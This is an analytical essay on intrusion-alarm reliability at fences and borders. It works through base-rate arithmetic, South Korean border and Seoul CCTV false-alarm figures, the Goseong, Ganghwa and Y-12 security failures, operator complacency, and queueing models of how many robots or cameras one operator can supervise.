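When an alarm comes up, the operator needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of real intruders among all the events the sensor could report.

Let *p* be the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Out of *N* events, *Np* are intrusions, and the machine reports *NpH* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) events are harmless, and it reports *N*(1 − *p*)*F* of those by mistake. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms removes *N*:

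*share of alarms that are real* = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

At its high threshold, the better of the two imaginary cameras described earlier reported 84 of 100 staged intrusions (a hit rate of 84 per cent) and 23 of 1,000 harmless events (a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent). The table shows how its alarms would look to an operator at different base rates.

| Intrusions among all events | Share of alarms that are real |
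|---|---|
| 100 in 1,100 (the staged test) | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% |

The camera, software and threshold are the same in every row. Someone who watched the staged test would conclude that the alarms are usually correct, but at a quiet fence where one event in 100,000 is an intrusion, about one alarm in 2,700 is correct.

Catching more intruders hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. With a perfect hit rate, the share in the last row would rise only from one in 2,700 to one in 2,300. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a hundredth of its value instead would raise the share to 3.5 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real at the same hit rate, the camera could give only one false alarm in about 119,000 harmless events. That would require a *d′*, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, of about 5.3, compared with 3 for this camera.

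### South Korea's 320 false alarms a day

These calculations require someone to decide what counts as one event, which is difficult when a branch moves all night and could count as one event or many. The South Korean figure doesn't have this problem because it counts false alarms over time. Yang reports that the joint chiefs of staff analysed the system from February to June 2020 and found an average of one false alarm every 4 minutes 30 seconds per GOP company outpost. Landing birds and strong wind were among the causes.

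One false alarm every 270 seconds makes 320 a day, or about 117,000 a year. If one person crosses each outpost's stretch of fence every year, which is probably an overestimate, and the system detects every crossing, an operator would receive about 117,000 false alarms for each real one.

Software that removed 99 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones would still leave about three false alarms a day, or nearly 1,200 for each real crossing. To get down to one false alarm a week, it would have to remove more than 99.95 per cent of them.

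The joint chiefs made the study to justify buying a replacement system, according to Yang, so they had a reason to make the old one look bad. They could have done that without inventing anything, for instance by counting ten alarms set off by one gust as ten false alarms. The study covered February to June, which includes the spring winds but leaves out most of the summer rains and the autumn, so scaling its count up to a full year gives only a rough estimate. Even if the true rate was a tenth of the published one, the outpost still had 32 false alarms a day and more than 11,000 for each real crossing.

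Yang says that the first contractors all failed to meet the military's requirements, and that the military then relaxed them considerably because commanders at the time regarded installing the system as an achievement. Kim and colleagues confirm that the pilot project of 2006–07 and the first main project, in 2012, were both judged "unfit for combat". They don't say that the requirements were relaxed, so that claim rests on Yang's account.

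Hundreds of false alarms a day do not prove that a system will detect a real intruder. Yang's *Analysis Results of Defection Across the Fence Released Today* reports that the fence sensors malfunctioned when a defector crossed in November 2020, and that the joint chiefs invited reporters to an outpost in Inje to explain why. One crossing is not enough to calculate a hit rate.

### What AI image analysis has changed

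South Korea has since added software that analyses the camera pictures. NK News' *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment* describes the first step, a trial in the army's 22nd Division that the defence ministry announced after a North Korean man crossed near Goseong in February 2021. A military official told Yang that no local officer understood what kind of AI equipment it was or how it worked.

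DAPA started a larger upgrade in 2022 and signed a contract with the security company S-1 in November 2023. S-1 had also been a contractor in the early project that failed its tests. The software is supposed to distinguish people from animals, and the agency expected it to make life easier for frontline troops by minimising false alarms, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea to strengthen border surveillance with AI technology*. Daum's *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance* also claims that thermal and short-wave infrared cameras keep the system operational regardless of weather. The cameras may stay on in any weather, but thick fog physically limits their ability to pick out a person.

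The army switched the new system on in the 22nd Division on 3 January 2025. *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) mentions a successful purchase test in 2023 and says that AI analysis ensures more accurate monitoring at night and in bad weather. These announcements are the buyer's account of its own purchase, and none of them gives a hit rate or a count of false alarms.

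Seoul has published figures for its street cameras, which run similar software. At the end of 2025, about 57,000 of its 120,000 cameras could analyse their own pictures. The city spent a year retraining the software on its own false alarms and adapting it to each district, according to Park (박, 2026), in *서울시, ‘상황읽는 생성형 AI’ CCTV 도입* ("Seoul introduces CCTV with generative AI that reads situations"). False alerts fell by 92 per cent, from 4.54 million a month to 350,000, or from an average of between two and three a day per camera to one every five days.

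This is good evidence that retraining on local pictures can remove most false alarms. If the border software achieved the same reduction, an outpost that had 320 a day would have about 25, or roughly one an hour. But the border software might not do as well. Street cameras watch lit areas at short range, where there are few deer, and they look for events such as a person collapsing, which are far more common in a city of millions than crossings are at a border post.

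Seoul also says that the accuracy of its cameras rose from 36 to 81 per cent. If accuracy means the share of alerts that are correct, then the 4.54 million false alerts were 64 per cent of the total, and about 2.6 million alerts a month were correct. After retraining, the 350,000 false alerts were 19 per cent of the total, and about 1.5 million were correct. On this reading, the cameras now report some 40 per cent fewer real events. Either the software has become stricter and misses more, or real events became much rarer, or "accuracy" means something else. The published figures do not show which, and the 92 per cent fall in false alerts does not by itself tell an owner whether the cameras miss more real events.

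South Korea's national auditor, a more independent source, found in January 2026 that public-safety AI such as intelligent CCTV was inaccurate because it lacked training data, according to KBS World's *Badan Audit Korsel Umumkan Hasil Pemeriksaan yang Dilakukan AI* ("South Korean audit agency announces the results of its examination of AI"). The two accounts can both be right, because the auditor may have looked at cameras that had not yet been retrained as Seoul's were.

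In a separate report, the auditor examined the training data that public bodies produce. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *1조6000억 쏟은 공공 AI 데이터 '거기서 거기'* ("Public AI data that cost 1.6 trillion won is much the same") reports that 9 of the 20 bodies producing the most training data released it without any outside quality check. The state motorway company had collected 2,680 pictures from road cameras but left out the position coordinates, which made them useless for training. The audit did not cover the border, and the army may be more careful, but a buyer still has reason to ask what pictures the software was trained on and who checked the labels.

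### What an accuracy percentage counts

Sellers of detection software often quote accuracy as a single percentage. South Korea's smart-city portal, smartcity.go.kr (2024), lists a video analysis product with an accuracy of "99.2% for people". Even a figure this high could mean several very different things at a fence.

An accuracy of 99.2 per cent might be the proportion of individual pictures that the software judges correctly. A camera that analyses one picture a second judges 86,400 a day, so it would make about 690 mistakes daily. The figure might instead be the proportion of moving objects that the software classifies correctly, which would mean four mistakes a night if it sees 500 objects. Or it might be the proportion of nights without any mistake, in which case the camera would go wrong on about three nights a year. An owner can plan a control room around any of these rates, but has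 to know which one applies.

Even when the unit is settled, an accuracy figure does not distinguish misses from false alarms. If one event in 100,000 is an intrusion, a camera that never raises an alarm is right 99.999 per cent of the time. That is more accurate than the product on the portal, but the camera is useless as a sentry because it misses every intruder. A useful claim therefore includes hits and false alarms from the same trial, the resulting number of false alarms per camera per day, and where and in what weather the seller measured them.

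Independent testing deals with part of this. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) certifies intelligent cameras by running their software on a fixed set of videos and scoring how well it detects particular events, according to ZDNet Korea's *씨이랩, KISA 지능형 CCTV인증 획득* ("Xiilab obtains KISA intelligent CCTV certification"). Xiilab received its certificate for arson after its software detected at least 90 per cent of fires in ordinary and infrared video. The certificate is the country's only official one of its kind and covers events including intrusion, loitering and abandonment, according to ZDNet Korea's *지미션, KISA 지능형 CCTV 인증 획득…공공안전 기술력 입증* ("Jimission obtains KISA intelligent CCTV certification, proving its public-safety technology").

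A shared set of videos improves on sellers' own tests because every product is tested on the same footage and no company can choose easy clips. But a test collection needs many intrusions to measure a hit rate, so its base rate of intrusions is far higher than a real fence's. It also can't include the goat track, floodlight and patch of reeds at the buyer's site. A certified product is worth trying at the site, but the trial has to run long enough to include bad weather and count every false alarm.

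### People unlike those in the training pictures

Training adjusts the network until it gives high scores to the people in the training pictures and low scores to everything else. The network is not given a definition of a person, so it relies on whatever the labelled people had in common, such as an upright outline with a head on top and two legs that swing in turn. If nearly all of them were adults walking normally, a child, a wheelchair user or a farmer bent under a bundle of brushwood will share fewer of those features and may get a lower score. If the score falls below the threshold, the machine raises no alarm. A human guard who sees an odd shape beside the fence can use general knowledge to consider what it might be, but the network has none.

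Movement causes the same difficulty. Ryu and Kim (2023), in *AI-Based Intelligent CCTV Detection Performance Improvement*, point out that even people often disagree about whether someone on camera is behaving abnormally. Software that learns from such uncertain labels produces many misses as well as false alarms. They propose clearer labelling criteria, which should help with behaviour developers can describe beforehand. In December 2025, for example, one of Seoul's cameras, whose software had a category for people who have fallen down, correctly reported a person lying on a ventilation grate, and an operator called the police. But developers cannot define a category for everything a person might do beside a fence.

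An overall hit rate can hide this weakness. If 98 of the 100 people in a test walk upright, software that detects all of them but misses the other two still scores 98 per cent. Buyers can ask for separate results for people of different sizes, in different postures and carrying different loads, with enough examples of each to make the results reliable.

Border forces also have very few recordings of real infiltrators to train the software on. Developers have to use soldiers or actors as stand-ins, and the software learns how those people move. False alarms, by contrast, arrive by the thousand and are easy to collect. Retraining mostly on false alarms, as Seoul did, teaches the software to dismiss more kinds of thing, possibly including an unusual-looking person. The remedy is to repeat the hit-rate test after each retraining, using people who were not in the training pictures.

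Real intruders also differ from test subjects because they don't want to be detected. Trained people have deliberately evaded person detectors in military tests, so a hit rate measured on cooperative walkers is best treated as an upper limit. As a precaution, the system can alert the operator to any large moving object it cannot classify, at a lower priority than a recognised person. This catches some intruders who would otherwise be missed, but most of the extra alarms will be deer and branches, and the operator has to look at them all.

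## How operators judge alarms and why they dismiss real ones

An alarm leads to a response only if the operator believes it. If a camera raises an alarm for 95 per cent of intruders and the operator accepts half of those alarms as real, the site responds to 47.5 per cent of intruders (0.95 × 0.5). A buyer who had seen only the camera's test results would expect it to respond to twice as many.

### Two detectors in series

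The machine and the operator are two detectors in series, so an intruder gets through if either of them fails. Let *H* be the machine's hit rate and *b* the share of real alarms that the operator accepts:

*share of intruders that get a response* = *H* × *b*

Improving the weaker detector helps more. In the example above, a camera with a hit rate of 0.99 would raise the result only from 0.475 to 0.495. An operator who accepted 60 per cent of real alarms instead of 50 would raise it to 0.57.

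The two rates also affect each other. A lower threshold raises the machine's hit rate but adds false alarms, and an operator who gets more false alarms may accept fewer real ones. The table shows this for the better of the two imaginary cameras described earlier, using guesses for the operator's figures.

| Camera threshold | Machine's hit rate | False alarms per 1,000 harmless events | Real alarms the operator accepts | Intruders that get a response |
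|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 159 | 60% | 59% |
| High | 84% | 23 | 90% | 76% |

If the guesses are right, the site does better with the setting at which the camera misses more intruders. Sorkin and Woods (1985) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Systems with Human Monitors*. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the machine and operator together, and that choosing it to suit the operator's workload can greatly improve the results.

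An operator who also watches the screens between alarms may catch intruders the site would otherwise miss. If she notices a share *w* of intruders unaided, the site responds to 1 − (1 − *Hb*)(1 − *w*) of them. With *w* at 0.2, that share rises from 0.475 to 0.58. This assumes that her misses are independent of the machine's, which is only partly true because fog and bushes hide people from both. In the worst case, she notices only intruders whose alarms she would have accepted anyway, and the share stays at 0.475. She also can't keep watching like this for long, for the reasons Mackworth found.

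*w* is more useful if the operator forms her own opinion before she learns the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people advice from an AI system with combining separate human and AI judgements, and reports that the separate judgements improve accuracy. A control room could do this by hiding the software's label ("person, 87 per cent") until the operator has judged the clip. But if she sees only clips that set off an alarm, she already knows the software found something.

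### Goseong, 16 February 2021

Early on 16 February 2021 a North Korean man in a diving suit came ashore near Goseong, on South Korea's east coast, after swimming for about six hours. Military cameras recorded him ten times, and soldiers missed him the first eight. The times in the table come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's investigation, as reported in Yang's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times* and Daum News' *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*.

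| Time | Event | Alarm or response |
|---|---|---|
| 1:05–1:38 | Four coastal cameras record him five times | Two alarms, no response |
| 1:40–1:50 | He passes under the coastal fence through a drain 90 cm wide | The unit doesn't know the drain exists |
| 4:12–4:14 | Fence cameras record him three times as he walks south | No alarm, and nobody notices |
| 4:16–4:18 | Cameras at a checkpoint record him twice | A guard notices him |
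| 4:47 | The report reaches key departments and officials | 31 minutes after the guard noticed him |
| 7:27 | Soldiers capture him | More than six hours after he landed |

Soldiers failed to act on the two alarms for different reasons. The first sounded while a soldier was adjusting the surveillance system. He took it for an error and ignored it, an official told the Yonhap news agency, according to KPBS's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours*. Another soldier missed the second because he was on a work-related phone call, so he apparently never judged whether it was real.

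The Joint Chiefs blamed the soldiers on duty for not following procedure, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021). The soldiers' lapse explains only part of the failure. The Korea Times (2021) had reported two days earlier that the system is supposed to sound an alarm at the guarding unit whenever a camera picks up a moving object. If each alarm belonged to one recording, no alarm sounded for six of the eight recordings that the soldiers missed. They could have caught him on those six only by looking at the right screen at the right moment, as the guard at the checkpoint eventually did.

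If each of the eight recordings had independently had a 0.475 chance of prompting a response, as calculated above, all eight would have failed in only about one crossing in 170. Either the real chance was much lower or the failures had common causes, such as a busy crew or badly adjusted software. We can't tell which from a single crossing that became famous because it went wrong.

Inspectors who visited the division the following month found frequent false alarms, which they attributed to the age of its surveillance system (Yang, 2021). Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the coastal cameras. At the rate measured on the land border in 2020, one every four and a half minutes, the crew would have had about seven false alarms in the 33 minutes when the two real ones sounded. The division was also stretched, guarding 30 kilometres of land border and 70 kilometres of coast, while other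 divisions on the border guarded 25 to 40 kilometres of land.

South Korean surveillance sometimes works as intended. DW described a later crossing in which equipment detected a North Korean man near a stream inside the Demilitarized Zone between three and four in the morning, and soldiers followed him for 20 hours through thick forest until they could bring him out. Investigators publish detailed timelines mainly of failures, so we can't tell from the known cases how often operators judge alarms correctly.

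### Ganghwa and Y-12

In July 2020 a 24-year-old man who had earlier defected to South Korea returned to the North by way of Ganghwa Island. He got out of a taxi at 2:18 a.m., and a sentry 200 metres away saw its lights but neither checked nor reported them. By 2:46 he had crawled past damaged bars in a drain and entered the Han River. He appeared in five camera recordings and two thermal observation device recordings on his way to the northern shore. The soldiers took him for floating debris, according to Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. The military learned of his crossing eight days later, from North Korean reports.

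This was a failure of assessment. A swimmer's head looks like debris at night, and the river carries far more debris than swimmers. More cameras of the same kind would probably have produced more images that looked like debris.

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12, a US nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. They cut through three fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The alarms worked, and the guard force knew at once that several had gone off. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), an investigation by the US Energy Department's internal watchdog, describes what went wrong next:

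- An officer inside the building checked the fence with a camera that could turn and zoom. The camera showed the activists breaking in, but he did not see them.
- Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or the viewing glass.
- Officers heard hammering on the outer wall and assumed that it came from maintenance workers, who often turned up at night unannounced.
- A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. The officers didn't learn of such faults at the start of a shift and often discovered them only when they tried to use the equipment.

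Site rules allowed staff to check alarms with a turning camera only if it was locked in position, partly because an intruder can watch which way a moving camera points and stay out of its view. Another security device had a broken feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Staff had tested only whether the equipment sent a signal, and nobody could say how long the feature had been broken.

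False alarms probably contributed, though the evidence is weaker than some retellings suggest. *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, from POGO, a group that campaigns on government waste, says that guards ignored the alarms because false ones were routine and the cameras were broken. The inspector general's report describes a slow and inept response. It cites a senior official's opinion that false alarms, together with the habit of sending officers to cover for broken equipment instead of repairing it, may have led to complacency.

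Two months before the break-in, another Energy Department office had assessed the alarm system and found that it was highly likely to detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarms, which means the department had measured *H* but not *b*.

Y-12 had begun switching to a new alarm system around the end of 2011, some months before the break-in, and finished the project in 2013 at a cost of more than $50 million. Engineers connected the system to the old sensors, and because it was more sensitive than the old one, false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 per cent. The site took steps to reduce them after the break-in. But from May 2012 to July 2014 they made up, on average, more than 35 per cent of the alarms operators handled, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National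 Security Complex* (2015). The rest almost certainly were not intruders either, and presumably came mostly from staff, maintenance and tests. The operators told the auditors that the constant distraction made them less efficient. Their screens also showed maps cluttered with car parks and labelled differently from the old ones. Users had listed almost 200 such problems before the changeover, but the project manager put off fixing them until the system was running.

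### The cry-wolf effect and automation complacency

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly, or less often, to alarms that have usually been false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the effect to makers setting alarm thresholds very low so that the machine misses as few dangerous events as possible. Most alarms are then false, and users stop trusting them.

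Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used alarms to interrupt people who were busy with another task. Of these alarms, 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. If guards did the same at an outpost where one alarm in 117,000 is real, they would almost never respond. Real guards probably respond more often, because a glance at a screen takes a few seconds and doesn't always mean leaving another job, but they may not look carefully.

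In some other experiments, people did not respond less to less reliable alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. One study even found that false alarms could help, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard. Driving experiments may be a poor guide to guard duty, however, because drivers can see the road themselves, while operators often have only the camera picture.

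Automation complacency means checking a machine's output less carefully because it is usually right or because its alarms usually mean nothing. The best-known experiment on complacency about machines that are usually right is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants steered a cursor and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally failed to correct a fault. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch had little trouble catching the failures.

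Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. These findings fit the Goseong case well, since both soldiers were doing something else when the alarms sounded. They also suggest that moving phone calls and system adjustments to another desk might help more than further training.

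### Why dismissing an alarm is usually the best guess

A diligent and attentive operator can miss most intruders by trying to be right as often as possible. Suppose that 3.5 per cent of alarms are real, as with the imaginary camera where one event in 1,000 was an intrusion, and that the operator can tell people from harmless things in the clips with a *d′* of 2. To make the fewest mistakes, she should accept an alarm only if the clip looks at least 27 times as typical of an intruder as of a false alarm, because false alarms are 27 times as common. She will then be right about 97 per cent of the time but dismiss about three-quarters of the real intruders.

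She treats all errors as equally bad, which may be a mistake. If those running the site consider a missed intruder 100 times worse than a wasted response, she should accept any clip that looks at least a quarter as typical of an intruder as of a false alarm. With the same eyesight, she would then catch 95 per cent of the intruders whose alarms reach her, but she would also send a guard out for 36 per cent of the false alarms. At an outpost with 320 false alarms a day, that is about 115 wasted trips. Commanders who order operators to take every alarm seriously without providing people to make those trips can expect operators to gradually go back to demanding stronger evidence.

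Operators seem to be slow to change their thresholds. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test an earlier finding that people shift their threshold in the direction of a machine's verdict, but less than they should. Such an operator would give an alarm too little weight and also be too ready to report something when the machine gave no alarm.

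Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to anyone who has to catch an AI system's mistakes. They argue that oversight is effective only if it reliably detects errors, and that researchers should separately measure how well overseers can tell errors from correct outputs and how ready they are to report an error. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

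In this account, the signal that the operator must detect is a mistake by the machine. An operator who recognises that a deer set off an alarm scores a hit, while one who dismisses a real intruder has wrongly judged the machine to be mistaken. Guards correctly dismiss false alarms hundreds of times a day but hardly ever find out when they have dismissed a real intruder. A control room that counts only correctly dismissed false alarms will therefore reward the operators who dismiss the most alarms.

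*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds on this account by listing what overseers need. They must first be able to notice the relevant cues. Bad screens, too little viewing time and poor training can all prevent this. The cluttered maps at Y-12 are an example, and replacing the operator would not have fixed them.

Recent experiments give little reason to think that a machine's help automatically improves human judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the answers of an AI system they knew to be usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give such judges useful help. The closest experiment to guard work, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, simulated a search for undersea threats. Alert participants wrongly identified about 80 per cent of the harmless objects as targets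 without the machine's cues and 82 per cent with them, which is no real difference. The task was evidently very hard, so cues might help more with clearer pictures. These figures also cover only false alarms, not how many real threats the cues helped people find.

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm looks the same whether the software calculates a high or low probability of a threat. A graded alarm shows the difference, for example with red and amber. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms on people who had to keep a cursor on target while deciding whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. They found that automatic alerts could improve performance on both tasks, and that showing how likely a signal was helped people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load.

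For the better imaginary camera, a red alarm could mean a score above the high threshold and an amber alarm a score between the two thresholds. On a night with 1,000 harmless events, the operator would get about 23 false red alarms and 136 false amber ones. Intruders would set off a red alarm 84 per cent of the time and an amber one 14 per cent of the time. If one event in 1,000 is an intrusion, 3.5 per cent of red alarms are real but only 0.1 per cent of amber ones. The grading therefore directs the operator's attention to the alarms most likely to be real. But she may soon stop looking at amber alarms, and would then miss the one intruder in seven who sets off only an amber alarm.

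Owners can limit that loss by having amber alarms trigger a check by a second sensor or a drone instead of a person. They also need to verify that the grades are accurate, because a confident score can be wrong in fog or snow.

### Showing the picture

When an alarm opens the video clip that triggered it, with a box around the moving object, the operator doesn't have to search for the object. This might have kept soldiers from dismissing the first alarm at Goseong, since a soldier who suspects an error can change his mind if he sees a man on the beach. No published trial seems to have measured the benefit at a border, and other cases suggest that pictures alone may not be enough. Soldiers at Ganghwa had pictures but took what they saw for debris, and the officer at Y-12 had the activists on his screen.

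Operators also need footage from the right time to check an alarm. On 1 January 2022, a man climbed the fence into the Demilitarized Zone at 6:36 p.m. An alarm sounded and the army sent six units to check the fence, but they found no trace of him. Soldiers then reviewed the camera recordings at the wrong time because the server's clock was off, according to Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*. The pictures were also blurry. Nearly three hours passed before a thermal device picked him up inside the zone, and soldiers at first assumed that he was coming south.

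If the system saved each clip with its alarm, operators would not have to search for it by time. This would use some storage and network capacity. A less obvious drawback is that operators may look only inside the box around the detected person and miss a second person elsewhere in the picture.

### Planted test targets

A control room can insert recorded intrusions among its live alarms and tell the operator immediately afterwards whether she accepted them. Airports do something similar with X-ray pictures of bags. At an outpost with 320 false alarms a day, planting one clip in each eight-hour shift would raise the share of alarms that show a person from one in 117,000 to about one in 108. This should make operators more willing to report what they see, although in the experiment described earlier, planting targets helped mainly with the kind of target planted.

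Planted clips also measure *b*, which almost nobody publishes. If an operator accepts 50 out of 100 clips, the estimated rate is 50 per cent, give or take about ten points. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe regulators' choice between simple checklists, which may not work, and thorough experiments, which are expensive. Planted clips would be a fairly cheap experiment, run during ordinary work.

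However, they test only the operator. Sending a person to walk up to the fence at night tests the sensor, the software and the operator together, but it costs more, and on an armed border the person may be shot at. In either kind of test, someone must be able to stop the response before guards set out. Operators may also come to assume that any clear picture of a person is a test, so they must be required to treat every one as real until the system identifies it as a test.

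### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on which alarms she sees. If two reviewers each accept half of the real alarms independently, and either can start a response, they accept 75 per cent between them. Because the camera detects 95 per cent of intruders, the site then responds to 71 per cent of them. But if the second reviewer sees only the alarms that the first has accepted, and both must agree, the site responds to 24 per cent. Many organisations use the second arrangement because it saves work and prevents embarrassing false reports.

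The 75 per cent figure is optimistic, because two people who look at the same poor picture and expect to see a deer will often make the same mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams, like individuals, trust automation too much. Goseong's situation room already had more than one person on duty. A reviewer in another building who doesn't know the first verdict would be more independent.

Having a second person review every alarm would also double the reviewing time. At 30 seconds each, 320 alarms take one person a little under three hours a day. Checking a random tenth of the dismissed alarms would take about 16 minutes. This would catch few intruders in time to stop them, but a supervisor could see which operators dismiss alarms too readily.

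### Forced acknowledgement

Some systems keep an alarm sounding until the operator responds. At Goseong this might have helped the soldier on the phone, who could have dealt with the alarm after his call. It would have done little to help his colleague, who noticed the alarm but thought it was an error. Operators can also easily acknowledge an alarm without assessing it, as the officer at Y-12 did by silencing one without looking outside.

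A better version would clear the alarm only after the operator records whether she saw a person, an animal, a branch or nothing. She could still press "animal" without looking, but a supervisor could check her answers against the saved clips. At ten seconds per alarm, this would take almost an hour at the outpost with 320 alarms a day. On a windy night, when alarms come in bursts, the operator could be filling in forms about branches while a real intruder's alarm waits.

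## How many robots one operator can supervise

While an operator judges one alarm, alarms from her other robots wait. Giving her more robots saves the owner wages but lengthens those waits, and eventually she either falls behind or hurries through alarms without looking properly. Robotics researchers use the time each robot can manage alone to estimate how many she can supervise. Queueing theory shows how long alarms wait as she approaches that limit.

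### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention from its operator. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on the robot before leaving it alone again. If a patrol robot gets stuck about every 20 minutes and needs two minutes of remote driving to get free, its neglect time is about 20 minutes and its interaction time is two minutes.

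Fan-out is the largest number of robots one operator can keep working acceptably. While the patrol robot drives by itself for 20 minutes, the operator has time to help ten others for two minutes each. With the original robot, that makes 11:

*fan-out* = *neglect time* / *interaction time* + 1

Olsen and Goodrich set out these measures in 2003, and Olsen and Wood developed fan-out the following year. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2004 paper for the term. Crandall and Goodrich measured neglect time by recording how a robot's performance falls after its operator turns to something else. Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, which somebody has to choose. An owner who tolerates patrols that run ten minutes late will calculate a longer neglect time, and a higher fan-out, than one who requires the same robot to be on time.

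The answer of 11 assumes a perfect timetable. Each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, she notices at once, and she never takes a break. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because she needs a moment to work out what it was doing, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Their formula adds this waiting time to the interaction time:

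*fan-out* = *neglect time* / (*interaction time* + *waiting time*) + 1

With an average wait of three minutes, the example gives 20 / (2 + 3) + 1, or 5 robots instead of 11.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation in which one person controlled several drones. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even with highly automated drones that needed operators only for exceptions, capacity was 36 per cent lower than the simple formula predicted. More automation shortened the queue but did not ensure that operators noticed when a drone needed them.

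The corrected formula gives a conservative estimate when robots queue for the operator. If one robot waits while the operator helps another, the formula counts the same minutes twice, as waiting time for the first robot and as interaction time for the second. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 20 and two minutes, and queueing is the only cause of delay, five robots would wait less than a minute on average. The average would reach three minutes only with nine or ten robots. An owner who measures a three-minute wait at a site with five robots should therefore look for another cause, such as a screen that doesn't clearly show when a robot is stuck.

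Measured interaction times can also be misleading. An operator who has become complacent and clears alarms at a glance has very short interaction times, so a planner who relies on them would give her more robots.

### Alarms as a queue

Fan-out suits robots that need an operator's help to keep moving. A fixed camera seldom needs that kind of help, but it keeps raising alarms while earlier ones wait for the operator, so a queue is a better model of the operator's work.

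Suppose that each robot raises three alarms an hour and that the operator needs an average of two minutes for each. Seven robots then give her 42 minutes of work an hour, so she is busy 70 per cent of the time. Let *ρ* (rho) be this busy share and *s* the average time she spends on an alarm. If alarms arrive at random, handling times vary randomly, and she takes alarms in order of arrival, then:

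*average wait* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

The wait grows quickly because she has only her spare time, 1 − *ρ*, to catch up after several alarms arrive close together. The table gives the wait before she starts on an alarm and excludes the two minutes she needs to judge it.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Alarms that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.9 minutes | 5% |
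| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 7 | 70% | 4.7 minutes | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 8 minutes | 49% |
| 9 | 90% | 18 minutes | 70% |

Going from seven robots to nine adds less than a third to the operator's work but almost quadruples the wait, from about five minutes to 18. An intruder can walk about 400 metres in five minutes and about a kilometre and a half in 18. With ten robots, handling alarms would take up every minute of the hour and the queue would keep growing.

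These alarms come about 20 minutes apart and take two minutes each, much like the calls for help in the fan-out example, but that formula gave 11 robots. The results differ because a stuck robot sends no more calls until the operator frees it, while a camera with one alarm waiting can soon raise another.

The waits depend on the assumptions. If every alarm took exactly two minutes, the average wait would be half as long, 2.3 minutes for seven robots and 9 minutes for nine, but it would still rise steeply as the operator ran out of spare time.

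An experiment with people suggests a similar limit. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in a simulation and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and lost track of the situation. They proposed that performance starts to suffer when an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the table, that corresponds to more than seven robots. Because redirecting missiles differs from judging camera pictures, 70 per cent is a reasonable starting point for a guard control room but hasn't been established as a limit there.

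The number of robots one operator can supervise depends largely on false alarms, because they make up nearly all of the work. At 30 seconds per alarm, nine South Korean outposts with 320 false alarms a day each would keep one operator busy for 24 hours. If false alarms fell by 92 per cent, as they did on Seoul's street cameras, the same outposts would take less than two hours a day. Better detection software can therefore increase the number of robots per operator far more than a faster operator can, provided it doesn't reduce false alarms by missing intruders.

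### When many alarms arrive together

The averages assume that alarms arrive independently. In an attack they don't, because people who cross a fence in several places set off many sensors within a minute or two.

Suppose the operator with seven robots is idle when an attack begins, and each robot then raises three alarms at once. If she takes two minutes to judge each of the 21 alarms, the last one waits 40 minutes. Seven robots raise about 184,000 alarms a year, so these 21 waits would lengthen the yearly average by roughly a tenth of a second. An owner who looked only at that average would not notice the delays during the attack.

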